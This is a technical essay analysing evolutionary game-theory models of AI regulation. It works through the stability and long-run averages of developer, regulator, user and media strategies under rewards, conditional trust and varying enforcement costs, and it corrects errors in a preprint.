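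This makes the cycle hard to detect in real data. A claim that an industry behaves well without much policing may be true, but it should be treated with caution, because the model predicts the same pattern just before violations return.

### Closed orbits, not a limit cycle

Alalawi and colleagues call this pattern a "stable limit cycle" in their 2024 preprint. A limit cycle is an isolated loop that attracts the paths around it, so the system would return to the same loop after a disturbance. The equations do not behave this way. With everyone adopting and the standard values, they are

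dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.5z − 0.5)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 1.5y).

Both rates are zero at y = 2/3 and z = 1/3. Now consider the quantity

K = y²(1 − y) × z(1 − z)².

The rate of change of its logarithm is (2 − 3y)(1.5z − 0.5) + (1 − 3z)(1 − 1.5y). The two products are equal in size and opposite in sign, so K never changes. It has its highest value, 16/729, at the central point, and each lower value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. The example that started at one half and one half has K = 1/64 and stays on that loop for ever. For other parameter values the conserved quantity is

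y^(b_fo − v − c_R) × (1 − y)^(c_R) × z^(c_P) × (1 − z)^(u − c_P).

Song, Duong and Han (2026) show in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* that a mixed equilibrium never attracts nearby paths when two populations each have two strategies and payoffs depend only on what the other population does. The equilibrium is either a saddle, which almost all nearby paths eventually leave, or a centre, which nearby paths circle without approaching. The game between developers and regulators at full adoption has this structure, and its mixed equilibrium is a centre.

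The distinction matters for policy because a system on closed loops does not recover from a shock. If a scandal suddenly raised the number of enforcing regulators, the system would move to another loop, perhaps with much wider swings, and stay there until something else disturbed it. The closed loops would also disappear if a few developers and regulators kept switching strategies at random. The paths would then spiral inwards and settle with a third of developers unsafe and about a third of regulators enforcing.

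The long-run averages, however, do not depend on which loop the system is on. The logarithm of z/(1 − z) changes at the rate −c_R + (1 − y)(b_fo − v). Over a complete loop z returns to its starting value, so this rate averages zero and the unsafe share must average c_R / (b_fo − v). By the same argument, the enforcing share averages c_P / u. These averages equal the two-player equilibrium rates, so a lower enforcement cost reduces violations here too.

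A larger reward also lowers that average without costing the government more. The government's average spending per developer is the reward multiplied by the rate of catches. It is 0.22 when the reward is 2 (a net reward of 1.5) and 0.19 when the reward is 3.5 (a net reward of 3), because the larger reward leaves only half as many violations to catch.

### When people keep using a harmful technology

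If ε is negative, users leave when too many developers are unsafe, and adoption can collapse before regulators respond. The journal abstract by Alalawi and colleagues gives a loose condition for rewards to bring some safe development and trust, which is that the technology "is not too risky". The averages can be used to calculate how much risk that allows.

Near full adoption, the unsafe share averages c_R / (b_fo − v) over a loop, so a user who adopts throughout gains on average

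b_U × [1 − (1 − ε)c_R / (b_fo − v)].

This is positive if

c_R(1 − ε) < b_fo − v.

Lower enforcement costs widen the range of technologies that can stay in wide use. With c_R = 0.5 and a net reward of 1.5, ε must be above −2 for widespread adoption to last. Adoption can therefore last even if an unsafe system does nearly twice as much harm as a safe one does good, because on average two thirds of developers are safe. The limit is −5 at c_R = 0.25 and −0.5 at c_R = 1. From c_R = 1.5 upwards, no harmful technology can stay in wide use.

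The condition concerns averages, so users may lose during part of each cycle. It also assumes that adoption starts high. Alalawi and colleagues ran the equations with a low enforcement cost and a net reward of 1.5, starting all three shares at either 10 or 50 per cent. At ε = −0.5, the higher start led to full adoption and an enforcement cycle, while the lower start led to no adoption. At ε = −1, both starts led to no adoption, even though ε is well above −2.

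The 50 per cent start fails at ε = −1. Half of developers are safe, so a user's expected gain and loss cancel out. An unsafe developer meets both an adopting user and an enforcing regulator a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.375, less than the 0.5 it saves. Regulators find an unsafe system in use a quarter of the time, but they would need to find one a third of the time to cover their costs. Developers therefore become less safe and regulators enforce less. Users then begin to leave, which makes both problems worse.

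### Two corrections to the preprint

Between collapse and lasting adoption lies a mixed state in which all three groups are indifferent between their options. Setting the three gains to zero gives

x = c_R(1 − ε) / (b_fo − v)

y = −ε / (1 − ε)

z = c_P(b_fo − v) / (u c_R(1 − ε)).

The preprint by Alalawi and colleagues leaves c_R out of its formula for z, the share of regulators enforcing. At ε = −0.1, with the other standard values and a net reward of 1.5, the correct figures are 37 per cent of users adopting, 9 per cent of developers safe and 91 per cent of regulators enforcing. The preprint's formula would put enforcement at 45 per cent. Developers would then expect a penalty of only 0.25 from unsafe building, half of what they save, so they would not be indifferent between building safely and unsafely. The preprint also gives b_fo < v as a condition for this state, but b_fo must be greater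 than v, since otherwise x, the share of users adopting, would be negative.

The mixed state is unstable because its three eigenvalues sum to zero and have a positive product, which means at least one is positive. It acts as a tipping point, with paths on one side leading towards wide adoption and paths on the other towards none. The missing c_R hides how this tipping point depends on the cost of enforcement. When that cost falls, x falls and z rises, so adoption can pass the tipping point with fewer users but needs more regulators at work.

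The preprint also wrongly lists one corner as stable for negative ε whenever the safety cost is below the penalty. At this corner, everyone adopts, every developer is safe and every regulator is passive, which would be very attractive because AI would be safe with no enforcement costs. The corner is unstable because the developers' eigenvalue there is +c_P, which is positive. A developer that turns unsafe saves 0.5 and goes unpunished by the passive regulators, so others copy it. The sign of ε doesn't affect this, and the preprint correctly calls the corner unstable when ε is positive.

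A simulation can still easily make the corner look stable. If one developer in a million is unsafe, the unsafe share takes about 28 time units to reach half through imitation, and for most of that time a graph would show near-perfect compliance. In one of the preprint's runs, with ε = 0.01 and all shares starting at 10 per cent, the system reaches safe development with enforcement and then moves to safe development without it, but it cannot stay there.

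### Cheap enforcement in small populations

Alalawi and colleagues also studied low-cost enforcement in the version of their model with small populations and rare mutations. If unsafe AI still has some value to users, users adopt it whatever regulators do. When the reward for catching unsafe developers is small, regulators are passive and developers are unsafe. With larger rewards, the system moves between safe development with enforcement, safe development without it, and unsafe development with enforcement.

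The takeover probabilities make it possible to put numbers on this. With ε = 0.2, one of the values that Buscemi and colleagues use, the long-run shares of time are:

| Reward for a catch (b_fo) | Unsafe, passive | Unsafe, enforced | Safe, enforced | Safe, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 68% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 6% | 19% | 38% | 37% |

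A reward of 1 exactly covers the cost of enforcing and punishing. Regulators facing unsafe developers then have no preference between enforcing and staying passive, so enforcement spreads only by chance. Doubling the reward to 2 cuts the share of time that developers are unsafe from 74 to 34 per cent. A reward of 5 lowers it only to 25 per cent, and no reward could bring it below about 22 per cent.

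The floor exists because the reward only speeds up the regulators. Once they all enforce, safe development still has to start with a single developer and spread by imitation, at a speed that depends on the penalty and the safety cost. A larger penalty therefore reduces violations here, unlike in the two-player equilibrium. At a reward of 2, doubling the penalty to 3 lowers the unsafe share of time from 34 to 27 per cent. Halving the enforcement cost to 0.25 instead lowers it to 24 per cent, mainly because regulators save less by going passive and so keep enforcing for longer after developers comply.

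For technologies that do net harm when unsafe, Alalawi and colleagues report that users never adopt without conditional trust, even when the cost of enforcement is low. This is slightly exaggerated, since the same calculation gives adoption about 7 per cent of the time at ε = −0.1 and a reward of 2. The infinite-population equations still give a very different result, with lasting adoption possible down to ε = −2 if enough people adopt at the start.

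The results differ because the models let different shares of developers become unsafe. On a closed loop, some developers are always safe, and users can tolerate an unsafe period because the average outcome is good. With rare mutations, each group switches completely before another reacts, so every cycle includes a period in which all developers are unsafe. Users then have time to leave, after which regulators earn nothing from catches. Real markets probably fall between the two, since some developers would stay safe through a lax period for their own reasons. But the result suggests that a reward for catches works poorly for harmful technologies if regulators respond only after most of an industry has become unsafe.

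## When users watch the regulator: how cheap enforcement keeps development safe

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers gives them no incentive to keep enforcing once developers comply. Alalawi and colleagues therefore study a second remedy, conditional trust, in which users adopt an AI system only if they can see that the regulator enforces. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its users and the adoption revenue they bring.

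### The regulator's new payoff

In this version of the game, a user either trusts conditionally or never adopts. The symbol x now stands for the share of users who trust conditionally, which can be larger than the share who use AI. If x = 0.8 and half of regulators enforce, users adopt AI in only 40 per cent of encounters.

When a regulator with an enforcement cost of 0.5 meets a conditional user, its payoffs are:

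| | Regulator enforces | Regulator stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 3 + b_fo | 0 |

When users adopted regardless, a passive regulator earned 4 in both rows.

On average, then, enforcing costs c_R every time, brings in b_R whenever the user trusts conditionally, and brings in the net reward as well if the developer turns out to be unsafe. Compared with staying passive, the regulator gains

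−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y).

The middle term is new and doesn't depend on y, the share of safe developers. Suppose every user trusts conditionally and every developer is safe. With rewards alone, enforcing in this situation lowered a regulator's payoff by 0.5. Now enforcing raises the payoff by 3.5, because a regulator that doesn't enforce saves 0.5 but loses 4. This removes the cause of the enforcement cycle.

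The developers' gain from building safely is still −c_P + uxz. The users' gain from trusting conditionally, compared with never adopting, is

b_U z(y + ε(1 − y)).

This is the old expression multiplied by z, because a conditional user's choice makes no difference when the regulator is passive.

### When full adoption, safe development and enforcement are stable

Alalawi and colleagues leave out the stability test for this version, saying it resembles the one for rewards. The two tests use the same method but give very different results.

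Consider the corner where every user trusts conditionally, every developer is safe and every regulator enforces. A user who stops adopting loses b_U. A developer who turns unsafe saves c_P and loses u. A regulator who goes passive saves c_R and loses b_R. The three eigenvalues are therefore

−b_U, c_P − u and c_R − b_R,

and the corner is stable exactly when the safety cost is below the penalty and the enforcement cost is below the adoption revenue. With rewards alone, the regulators' eigenvalue at this corner was +c_R, so no reward of any size could make it stable.

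According to the journal abstract by Alalawi and colleagues, conditional trust works if the cost of regulation "is not too high". With the standard values, the test puts the limit at 4. Neither the reward nor the risk factor appears in the conditions, so the corner is stable even if the technology does enormous harm when unsafe and the government pays regulators nothing for catching unsafe developers.

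The penalty still has to exceed the safety cost. If it were only 0.3, developers would save 0.5 by being unsafe and lose less than that in fines. If unsafe systems are still worth something to users, there is then a stable state in which regulators enforce diligently, users trust them, and every system is unsafe. Conditional trust gives regulators a reason to inspect, but inspection doesn't deter developers when the fine is too small.

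### How much trust is needed at the start

The state in which nobody uses the technology also persists. In this state, no user trusts, every developer is unsafe and every regulator is passive. A lone developer who switches to safe development loses 0.5, and so does a lone regulator who starts to enforce. A lone user who starts to trust conditionally gains and loses nothing, because no regulator enforces and so the user never adopts. The eigenvalues are 0, −c_P and −c_R. The state is not strictly stable because one eigenvalue is zero. The share of conditional users can drift up or down without consequence, but nothing pushes the system out of this state.

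Enforcement starts to spread only when enough users are ready to respond to it. If all developers are safe, the share of conditional users must exceed

c_R / b_R.

If all developers are unsafe, it must exceed c_R / (b_R + b_fo − v). The minimum levels of trust are:

| Enforcement cost | All developers safe | All unsafe, no reward | All unsafe, net reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 14% | 9% |
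| 1 | 25% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 57% | 36% |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | never | 71% |

When enforcement costs 3.9, the good outcome only narrowly passes the stability test. A regulator would gain from enforcing only if nearly every user trusted, and one that went passive would lose only 0.1. In a population of 100 regulators, passivity would spread from a single regulator to all the others about 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy with no disadvantage. When enforcement costs 0.5, this practically never happens.

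The table also shows that rewards for catches, though unnecessary once the system has settled, lower the level of trust at which enforcement begins. A government could therefore offer them temporarily to get a new regulatory market going.

If a technology is worth something even when unsafe, x > c_R / b_R guarantees success, provided that the net reward isn't negative and that a few developers are safe and a few regulators enforce at the start. Users who trust conditionally then never do worse than users who stay out, so x cannot fall. Enforcement therefore grows until all regulators enforce, all users trust them, and the penalty makes developers safe.

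Development is harder to keep safe when the technology is harmful, because users lose by adopting it if too few developers are safe. Developers also need a reason to comply, which requires xz to exceed c_P / u, or one third. Conditional trust still works in some cases where rewards failed. With ε = −1 and all three shares starting at 50 per cent, adoption collapsed under a net reward of 1.5, but conditional trust leads to full adoption and safe development even with no reward. Developers become slightly less safe at first, but regulators gain almost 1.4 by enforcing, so enforcement spreads quickly and the expected penalty exceeds the safety cost before many users have left. A start of 10 per cent still fails at ε = −0.1, because developers turn unsafe faster than enforcement can grow, and eventually nobody uses the technology.

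### Simulations with cheap enforcement

Alalawi and colleagues also simulated conditional trust in small populations with an enforcement cost of 0.5. The populations settled on adoption, safe development and enforcement at every level of reward, whether ε was positive or negative.

According to the takeover probabilities, the system spends over 99 per cent of its time in this state in the long run at both ε = 0.2 and ε = −0.1, even if regulators receive no reward. When users adopted regardless and the reward was 2, the system had both safe development and enforcement only 33 per cent of the time.

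The state lasts because it can realistically end only if a lone unsafe developer takes over, which happens in about one in 200,000 attempts. Even then, regulators keep enforcing, and a safe developer takes over again in about one attempt in ten.

The population can escape the state without adoption only if conditional users first spread by chance. A single conditional user has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the user population, because conditional trust does not lower a user's payoff while regulators are passive. Once conditional users have taken over, a lone enforcing regulator earns 3 more than its peers and takes over 26 per cent of the time, and safe developers follow. In the replicator equations, by contrast, a population that starts low can remain there permanently. If a real market lost the public's trust, that trust might take a long time to drift back, and a government would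 probably do better to rebuild it deliberately.

### Users who adopt anyway

The game leaves out users who adopt without looking at the regulator. This is a serious omission if ε is positive. When the regulator is passive and the developer is unsafe, a conditional user stays out and gets 0, while a user who adopts anyway gets 0.8 at ε = 0.2. Refusing a poor but useful system therefore punishes the regulator but also leaves the user worse off. If the technology is harmful, refusing it is better for the user too, who would lose 0.4 by adopting at ε = −0.1.

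So users adopt conditional trust more readily when the technology is dangerous to them than when it is merely worse than it should be. Competition could help, because if several regulators certify rival systems, a user who avoids a passive regulator can buy a different system instead of going without. Alalawi and colleagues don't model users choosing among systems, but they suggest it as an extension.

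Fortunately, not everybody has to be discerning. Suppose all developers are safe, and let A_e be the share of users who adopt when a regulator enforces and A_p the share who adopt when it is passive. Enforcement pays if

(A_e − A_p)b_R > c_R.

A regulator therefore compares the cost of enforcement with the difference in adoption between when it enforces and when it doesn't. At an enforcement cost of 0.5, a difference of 12.5 percentage points is enough to make enforcement worthwhile. Seven in eight users could then adopt blindly and still get safe systems, as long as the eighth adopts only when the regulator enforces. At a cost of 2, half of users would have to be this discerning, and at 3.9, almost all of them.

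If some users bring in more revenue than others, the gap should be measured in revenue. A few hospitals, banks and government departments that insist on properly inspected systems might account for an eighth of a regulator's income, even if ordinary consumers ignore inspections.

In the formula, b_R is zero for an agency with a fixed annual grant, because none of its revenue depends on adoption. Users' opinions therefore give it no financial reason to enforce. Discerning users can still protect themselves by not adopting AI, but they cannot change what the regulator does unless its funding depends on adoption, as Buscemi and colleagues assume.

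### Should the media investigate developers or regulators?

Users seldom see inspections, so they need someone to tell them which regulators carry them out. Balabanova and colleagues therefore add a fourth population, the commentariat, made up of journalists and other opinion leaders who advise users whether to adopt. Commentators are also self-interested. They can investigate at a cost c_I, in which case their advice is always correct, or skip the investigation and be wrong with probability p_w. Good advice earns them a reputational benefit b_I, and bad advice reduces their payoff by c_w. Users either follow the advice or never adopt.

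Commentators investigate developers in one version of the model and regulators in the other. If they do investigate and users follow them, a regulator with cheap enforcement earns:

| Developer | Regulator | Media investigate developers | Media investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| safe | passive | 4 | 0 |
| unsafe | enforces | −0.5 | 3 + b_fo |
| unsafe | passive | 0 | 0 |

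When the media investigate developers, a regulator's payoff is always 0.5 higher if it stays passive. If the developer is safe, users adopt whether or not the regulator has acted. If the developer is unsafe, the media warn users away, so the regulator receives neither adoption revenue nor the reward for catching the developer, which also depends on adoption. When the media investigate regulators, the payoffs, and therefore the incentive to enforce, are the same as under conditional trust.

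Passive regulators do not necessarily mean unsafe AI. If the media expose an unsafe developer, it loses all its sales and earns 0, while a safe one earns 3.5. Losing the customer costs a developer 4, much more than the penalty of 1.5. The state in which the media investigate, users follow, developers are safe and regulators are passive is stable if

c_P < b_P and c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).

The enforcement cost doesn't appear here, so an active press could keep development safe even where official enforcement is too expensive. Balabanova and colleagues find this outcome in simulations where the media always investigate developers, and they call such reporting a form of soft regulation.

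The drawback is that there is nothing to fall back on. Suppose the media stop investigating and start to guess, with p_w = 0.5. Safe and unsafe developers then get the same sales, and with passive regulators there is no penalty, so developers turn unsafe. An enforcing regulator would now catch some of them, but only those that the media wrongly recommended, so its gain is at most

p_w(b_fo − v) − c_R.

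This is −0.25 at the values Balabanova and colleagues use for their equations, with a reward of 1 and a low enforcement cost. Regulators stay passive even though every developer is unsafe.

The easiest examples to find are about developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites the public ridicule after Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, a Guardian report that Apple's contractors listened to private Siri recordings, and a Vox investigation into OpenAI's exit contracts, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. Google adjusted its feature, Apple apologised and made the review of recordings opt-in, and OpenAI dropped the clauses. These cases are good evidence that bad publicity can change how AI companies behave, but not that publicity about a regulator's inspections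 would change how the regulator behaves, as conditional trust requires.

### The cost of investigating

As with developers, the media keep investigating regulators only if c_I is below p_w(b_I + c_w). This product is the chance of being wrong without an investigation, multiplied by how much worse off a commentator is after a wrong recommendation than after a correct one. Full adoption with safe development and enforcement is then stable if c_R is also below b_R and c_P is below u.

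Balabanova and colleagues set p_w at 0.5 and, in their numerical examples, c_w at 1. With these values, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if being right brings any reputational benefit, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if that benefit exceeds 9. In their simulations of small populations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators gained little from being right and lost little from being wrong. With stronger reputational incentives, the media reported accurately. Regulators could then relax if the reports were about developers, but kept enforcing if the reports were about them.

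The cost of checking on the regulator also has to stay low. A regulator may be able to enforce the rules for 0.5, but if outsiders need months to find out whether it does, journalists may not bother, and the regulator can then save the 0.5 by not enforcing. The easiest remedy is for regulators to publish enough about their inspections that outsiders can check them with little effort.

### How accurate does the information have to be?

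Advice without an investigation can still be useful if it is right more often than not. Suppose every commentator skips the investigation, every user follows their advice, and every developer is safe. An enforcing regulator gets a favourable recommendation with probability 1 − p_w, and a passive one gets it by mistake with probability p_w. The regulator's gain from enforcing is therefore

(1 − p_w)b_R − c_R − p_w b_R = (1 − 2p_w)b_R − c_R,

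and enforcement pays only if c_R is below (1 − 2p_w)b_R. With p_w = 0.25 the limit falls from 4 to 2. Other error rates give:

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Highest cost at which enforcement pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 40% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 |

Errors also weaken the penalty, because an enforcing regulator can fine an unsafe developer only when users adopt. The safety cost must be below (1 − p_w)u, which is 1.125 when p_w = 0.25, well above the standard safety cost of 0.5.

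When enforcement costs little, regulators can gain by enforcing even if public information about them is very poor. At c_R = 0.5, they gain until the advice is wrong almost 44 per cent of the time, whereas at c_R = 3.9, an error rate of just over 1 per cent makes them passive. A government that can do little to improve public information about regulators can therefore get a similar effect by lowering the cost of enforcement.

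The calculation assumes that the media are equally likely to misjudge good and bad regulators, which overstates the value of commentators who make little effort to tell them apart. If nine regulators in ten enforce, an outlet that praises every regulator is right 90 per cent of the time, but its praise gives no regulator a reason to enforce, because passive ones get it too. The value of an outlet's advice depends on how much more often it favours regulators that enforce, which is the gap in adoption, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. An outlet that exposed only one passive regulator in five and approved of all other regulators would create a gap of 20 points, which is enough when enforcement costs 0.5.

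### When users pay for information

The conditional-trust game assumes that users can see what regulators do without losing any payoff. This assumption is important. If checking instead lowers a user's payoff by 0.1, then once every regulator enforces and every developer is safe, a user who checks earns 3.9 and one who adopts without checking earns 4. Users therefore copy those who don't check. When fewer than 12.5 per cent of users still check, regulators gain by no longer enforcing. Safety then deteriorates until checking is worthwhile again.

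Correia da Fonseca and colleagues study a similar problem without a regulator. Their users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a bad outlet that gives random advice for free, or pay c_i to follow a good outlet that is right with probability q. In their main settings, q is 0.9, and the user and developer each gain 0.4 when the user adopts a safe system, before subtracting the developer's safety cost.

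A safe developer sells to a follower of the good outlet with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. The other kinds of user treat both developers alike. Building safely therefore pays only if the share of users who follow the good outlet exceeds

safety cost / ((2q − 1) × benefit of a sale).

At a safety cost of 0.1, this comes to 31 per cent. But when all developers are safe, a user who follows the good outlet earns 0.26, after paying 0.1 for advice that is sometimes wrong, while a user who always adopts earns 0.4. Users therefore stop paying for good reporting, unsafe developers return to exploit them, and good reporting becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find persistent cycles of this kind, and no realistic settings at which full cooperation is stable.

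The cycles can still keep a lot of development safe. In runs of the replicator equations, cooperation held up as long as good information cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25. It broke down above either limit. The outcome also depended on the initial shares, and 38.6 per cent of the 1,172,286 combinations tested ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting. Simulations with 100 users and 50 developers escaped from that state because a few users and developers kept trying new strategies at random.

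*Trust or Check?* models users who check an AI system for themselves. Users and developers meet for ten rounds, and each check costs the user something. Regulators appear only as a fine on unsafe developers. Some users never check, some check every round, and some check less as they gain confidence. One strategy is to check every round until three in a row have been safe, then check only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this costs just under half as much as constant checking.

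A state in which users adopt without checking and developers are safe is stable only if the fine exceeds the safety cost. The simulations use a fine of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, so the fine is far too low and safety depends on users checking. When the cost of checking is low, developers soon become safe. At a cost of 0.5, the system cycles between safe and unsafe development, and at a cost of 1, adoption eventually collapses.

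A small share of vigilant users is enough to keep development safe, for as long as that share persists. A safe developer in this model earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but a user who checks leaves after the first of the ten rounds, so the developer averages only 0.39 per round from that user. Unsafe development therefore earns more only if more than 89 per cent of adopting users never check. If 11 per cent do check, they protect everyone else, much as the discerning eighth does when users scrutinise regulators.

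The 11 per cent is hard to maintain because users who copy the most successful users will stop checking once developers are safe. In *Trust or Check?*, agents that learned from their own trial and error and went on experimenting continued to do some checking, even at higher checking costs. When they tried a random action 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. When they experimented very rarely and learned fast, every developer was unsafe once a check cost 1. This suggests paying somebody to stay vigilant, such as a consumer body or an academic testing centre, instead of relying on users to keep checking systems that always seem fine.

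### Can users tell a good regulator from a bad one?

The weakest part of the case for conditional trust is the assumption that users can watch the regulator. Powers, Linnyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *The stuff we swim in* that regulation alone will not lead to justifiable trust in AI, and they ask when people are right to trust the organisations that control a technology. To judge that, users would need to know what a regulator tests, how thoroughly it looks and what it does when it finds a problem, not only that it exists.

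Alalawi and colleagues propose ways to supply this knowledge. Governments could keep a register of AI models so that users can see which evaluations each system has undergone. Regulators could publish their planned experiments on a model in advance and later explain any changes, which would make it harder to pass off a cursory check as a thorough one. Academics and commentators could tell the public which regulators' methods are reliable. These proposals are sensible, but they come from the paper's discussion section, and the model itself assumes that every conditional user is correctly informed.

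A passive regulator would also have good reason to fake enforcement. Suppose it can spend 0.1 on press releases and checklists that convince a share f of conditional users that it is enforcing the rules. With all developers safe and all users conditional, faking earns 4f − 0.1. Real enforcement at a cost of 0.5 earns 3.5, so faking is more profitable only if it convinces more than 90 per cent of users. If real enforcement costs 2, convincing 53 per cent is enough, and if it costs 3.9, just over 5 per cent is enough. Costly enforcement therefore makes the incentive to fake it much stronger. It may also be harder for outsiders to judge, since costly evaluations tend to be technically difficult.

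Users may also find out too late. Suppose a regulator can be passive for k years before anyone notices, after which users stay away for m years. Ignoring any preference for earlier income, honest enforcement is the better choice if

m(b_R − c_R) > k c_R.

When enforcement is cheap, losing users' trust for one year can deter up to seven years of undetected neglect. That limit falls to one year at an enforcement cost of 2 and to about nine days at 3.9. At these higher costs, conditional trust would not deter neglect when the harms take years to surface, as with a hidden bias in a hiring system. It might also fail when enforcement is cheap if users forgive quickly.

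## When enforcement is expensive: passive regulators, intermittent enforcement and restricted access

Conditional trust keeps development safe only while a regulator spends less on enforcement than it earns from adoption. Alalawi and colleagues also ran their small-population simulations with an enforcement cost of 5 and adoption revenue of 4, to represent technologies so sophisticated that tools for detecting unsafe behaviour are hard to build. Evaluating a frontier model takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and public institutions have to compete with AI companies for both.

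### Simulations at an enforcement cost of 5

When users adopt AI regardless of what regulators do, the outcome is mostly the same as in the game without a reward for catching unsafe developers. Regulators are passive, developers are unsafe, and people use AI only if it still benefits them. This remained the main outcome as Alalawi and colleagues raised the reward.

Conditional trust made outcomes worse by reducing adoption where unsafe AI was still useful, because users now waited for a regulator that had no reason to act. Enforcement returned only when the reward was high enough, and even then it was intermittent.

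Suppose the reward is 3, for a net reward of 2.5. While developers are safe, an enforcing regulator pays 5 and earns 4, so it does better to go passive. Users then stay out, and developers have no reason to pay for safety. Once developers are unsafe, an enforcing regulator earns 4 from adoption plus the net reward of 2.5, which more than covers its costs. Regulators start enforcing again and users return, at first to unsafe systems, which are still worth 0.8 to them at ε = 0.2. The penalty then makes developers safe, so regulators no longer earn rewards and stop enforcing again.

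The takeover probabilities give these long-run shares of time at ε = 0.2:

| Reward for a catch (b_fo) | Users adopt regardless: AI in use | of which safe | Conditional trust: AI in use | of which safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 0% | – |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1% | 8% | half |
| 3 | 100% | 1% | 30% | half |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 34% | half |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 35% | half |

Conditional trust lowers users' average earnings at every reward in the table, slightly at a reward of 5 (from 0.84 to 0.80) and sharply at a reward of 10 (from 2.83 to 0.85). Discerning users made enforcement work well when it was cheap, but here they earn less because they avoid a useful product most of the time.

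Alalawi and colleagues report that trust, enforcement and safety never emerge at this cost when ε is negative, even with conditional trust. This slightly overstates the result when the harm is small. In the same calculation, AI is used about 18 per cent of the time at ε = −0.1 and a reward of 3, but only 4 per cent of the time at ε = −1.

The replicator equations show why conditional trust still helps regulators a little. With every user trusting conditionally, the net reward has to cover only c_R − b_R, which is 1, instead of the full 5. Over a complete cycle, the unsafe share of developers averages

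(c_R − b_R) / (b_fo − v),

or 40 per cent at a reward of 3. A third of regulators enforce on average, so users can use AI in only a third of encounters. Starting this cycle takes a lot of trust. If all developers are unsafe, enforcement grows only when more than 77 per cent of users trust conditionally.

### Outcomes at each level of cost

The table combines the thresholds from the last two sections for the case where the penalty exceeds the safety cost and the net reward is positive.

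| Users | Enforcement cost | Unsafe AI still useful (ε > 0) | Unsafe AI harmful (ε < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust conditionally | below b_R | stable enforcement, safe development and full adoption, given enough trust at the start | the same, but it needs a better start |
| trust conditionally | between b_R and b_R + (b_fo − v) | intermittent enforcement, with AI in use only while regulators enforce | intermittent only if (c_R − b_R)(1 − ε) < b_fo − v and trust starts high, otherwise no adoption |
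| trust conditionally | above b_R + (b_fo − v) | passive regulators, no adoption | passive regulators, no adoption |
| adopt regardless | below b_fo − v | cycles of enforcement and violation, with AI always in use | cycles only if c_R(1 − ε) < b_fo − v and adoption starts high, otherwise no adoption |
| adopt regardless | above b_fo − v | passive regulators, unsafe AI in use | passive regulators, no adoption |

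With a reward of 3, the enforcement-cost boundaries are 4 and 6.5 if users trust conditionally, and the boundary is 2.5 if they adopt regardless. At an enforcement cost of 3, regulators would be passive if users adopted regardless, but enforcement would be stable if users trusted conditionally. At a cost of 7, regulators are passive either way, and conditional trust affects only whether people use unsafe AI or no AI.

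### Do regulators restrict access?

When trust is conditional and enforcement is expensive, AI goes unused in the model because users refuse AI that no enforcing regulator has approved. Alalawi and colleagues describe this outcome as one in which "regulators restrict access to AI, deeming it unsafe". But regulators in their game can only enforce or be passive. They have no option to restrict access, and a passive regulator examines nothing, so it cannot deem AI unsafe.

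The description would fit a country where the law bans an AI system until a regulator approves it. If the cost of enforcement led the regulator to evaluate nothing, every system would stay off the market. In a country where developers may release whatever the law does not forbid, the same inaction would leave every system on sale.

Whether restricted access is a bad outcome depends on people whom the game leaves out. These are the payoffs per encounter at ε = 0.2 and an enforcement cost of 5:

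| Outcome | User | Developer | Regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe AI in use, passive regulator | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8.8 |
| safe AI in use, enforcing regulator | 4 | 3.5 | −1 | 6.5 |
| AI not in use, passive regulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three groups prefer unsafe AI to no AI. Restriction is better only if each unsafe system does more than 8.8 of harm to third parties, such as victims of fraud committed with it. This threshold is probably too high, since it counts the regulator's adoption revenue of 4 as a benefit to society. If that money comes from taxes, it is a transfer, and the threshold falls to 4.8. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 4,800 is equivalent, in expected value, to a certain loss of 4.8.

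Enforcement would usually be better than allowing unsafe AI or restricting access. If we assume that safe systems do no harm to third parties and leave out the transfer, safe AI with enforcement is worth 2.5 after society pays the full enforcement cost of 5. This is always better than having no AI, and better than unsafe AI once unsafe AI's harm to third parties exceeds 2.3. Restriction becomes the best choice only if enforcement costs more than 7.5, the total value of a safe system to its user and developer.

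At a cost of 5, restricted access is a failure of incentives, because society would gain from enforcement but the regulator would lose 1 by it. With conditional trust, a subsidy of just over 1 per developer towards the cost of evaluation would give the regulator a net gain from enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues similarly urge governments to build their own capacity to assess large AI systems and to subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

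The users' refusal also doesn't depend on how much the system harms others. Users who adopt regardless would keep using a system that caused third parties a harm of 100, as long as it was worth 0.8 to them, and conditional users would refuse a system that harmed no one if no regulator had looked at it.

Companies can also restrict access themselves. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game in which a government decides whether to regulate AI, companies then comply or evade, and the regulator either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Expensive enforcement can lead a government not to regulate. Strict rules can lead a company to leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China, or to hold back new products, as some have done in Europe.

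### Blocking as a third choice

Real regulators can often block a product, and blocking may cost them much less than finding out whether the product is safe. The following illustrative example, which is not a published model, adds blocking to the game where users adopt any available product.

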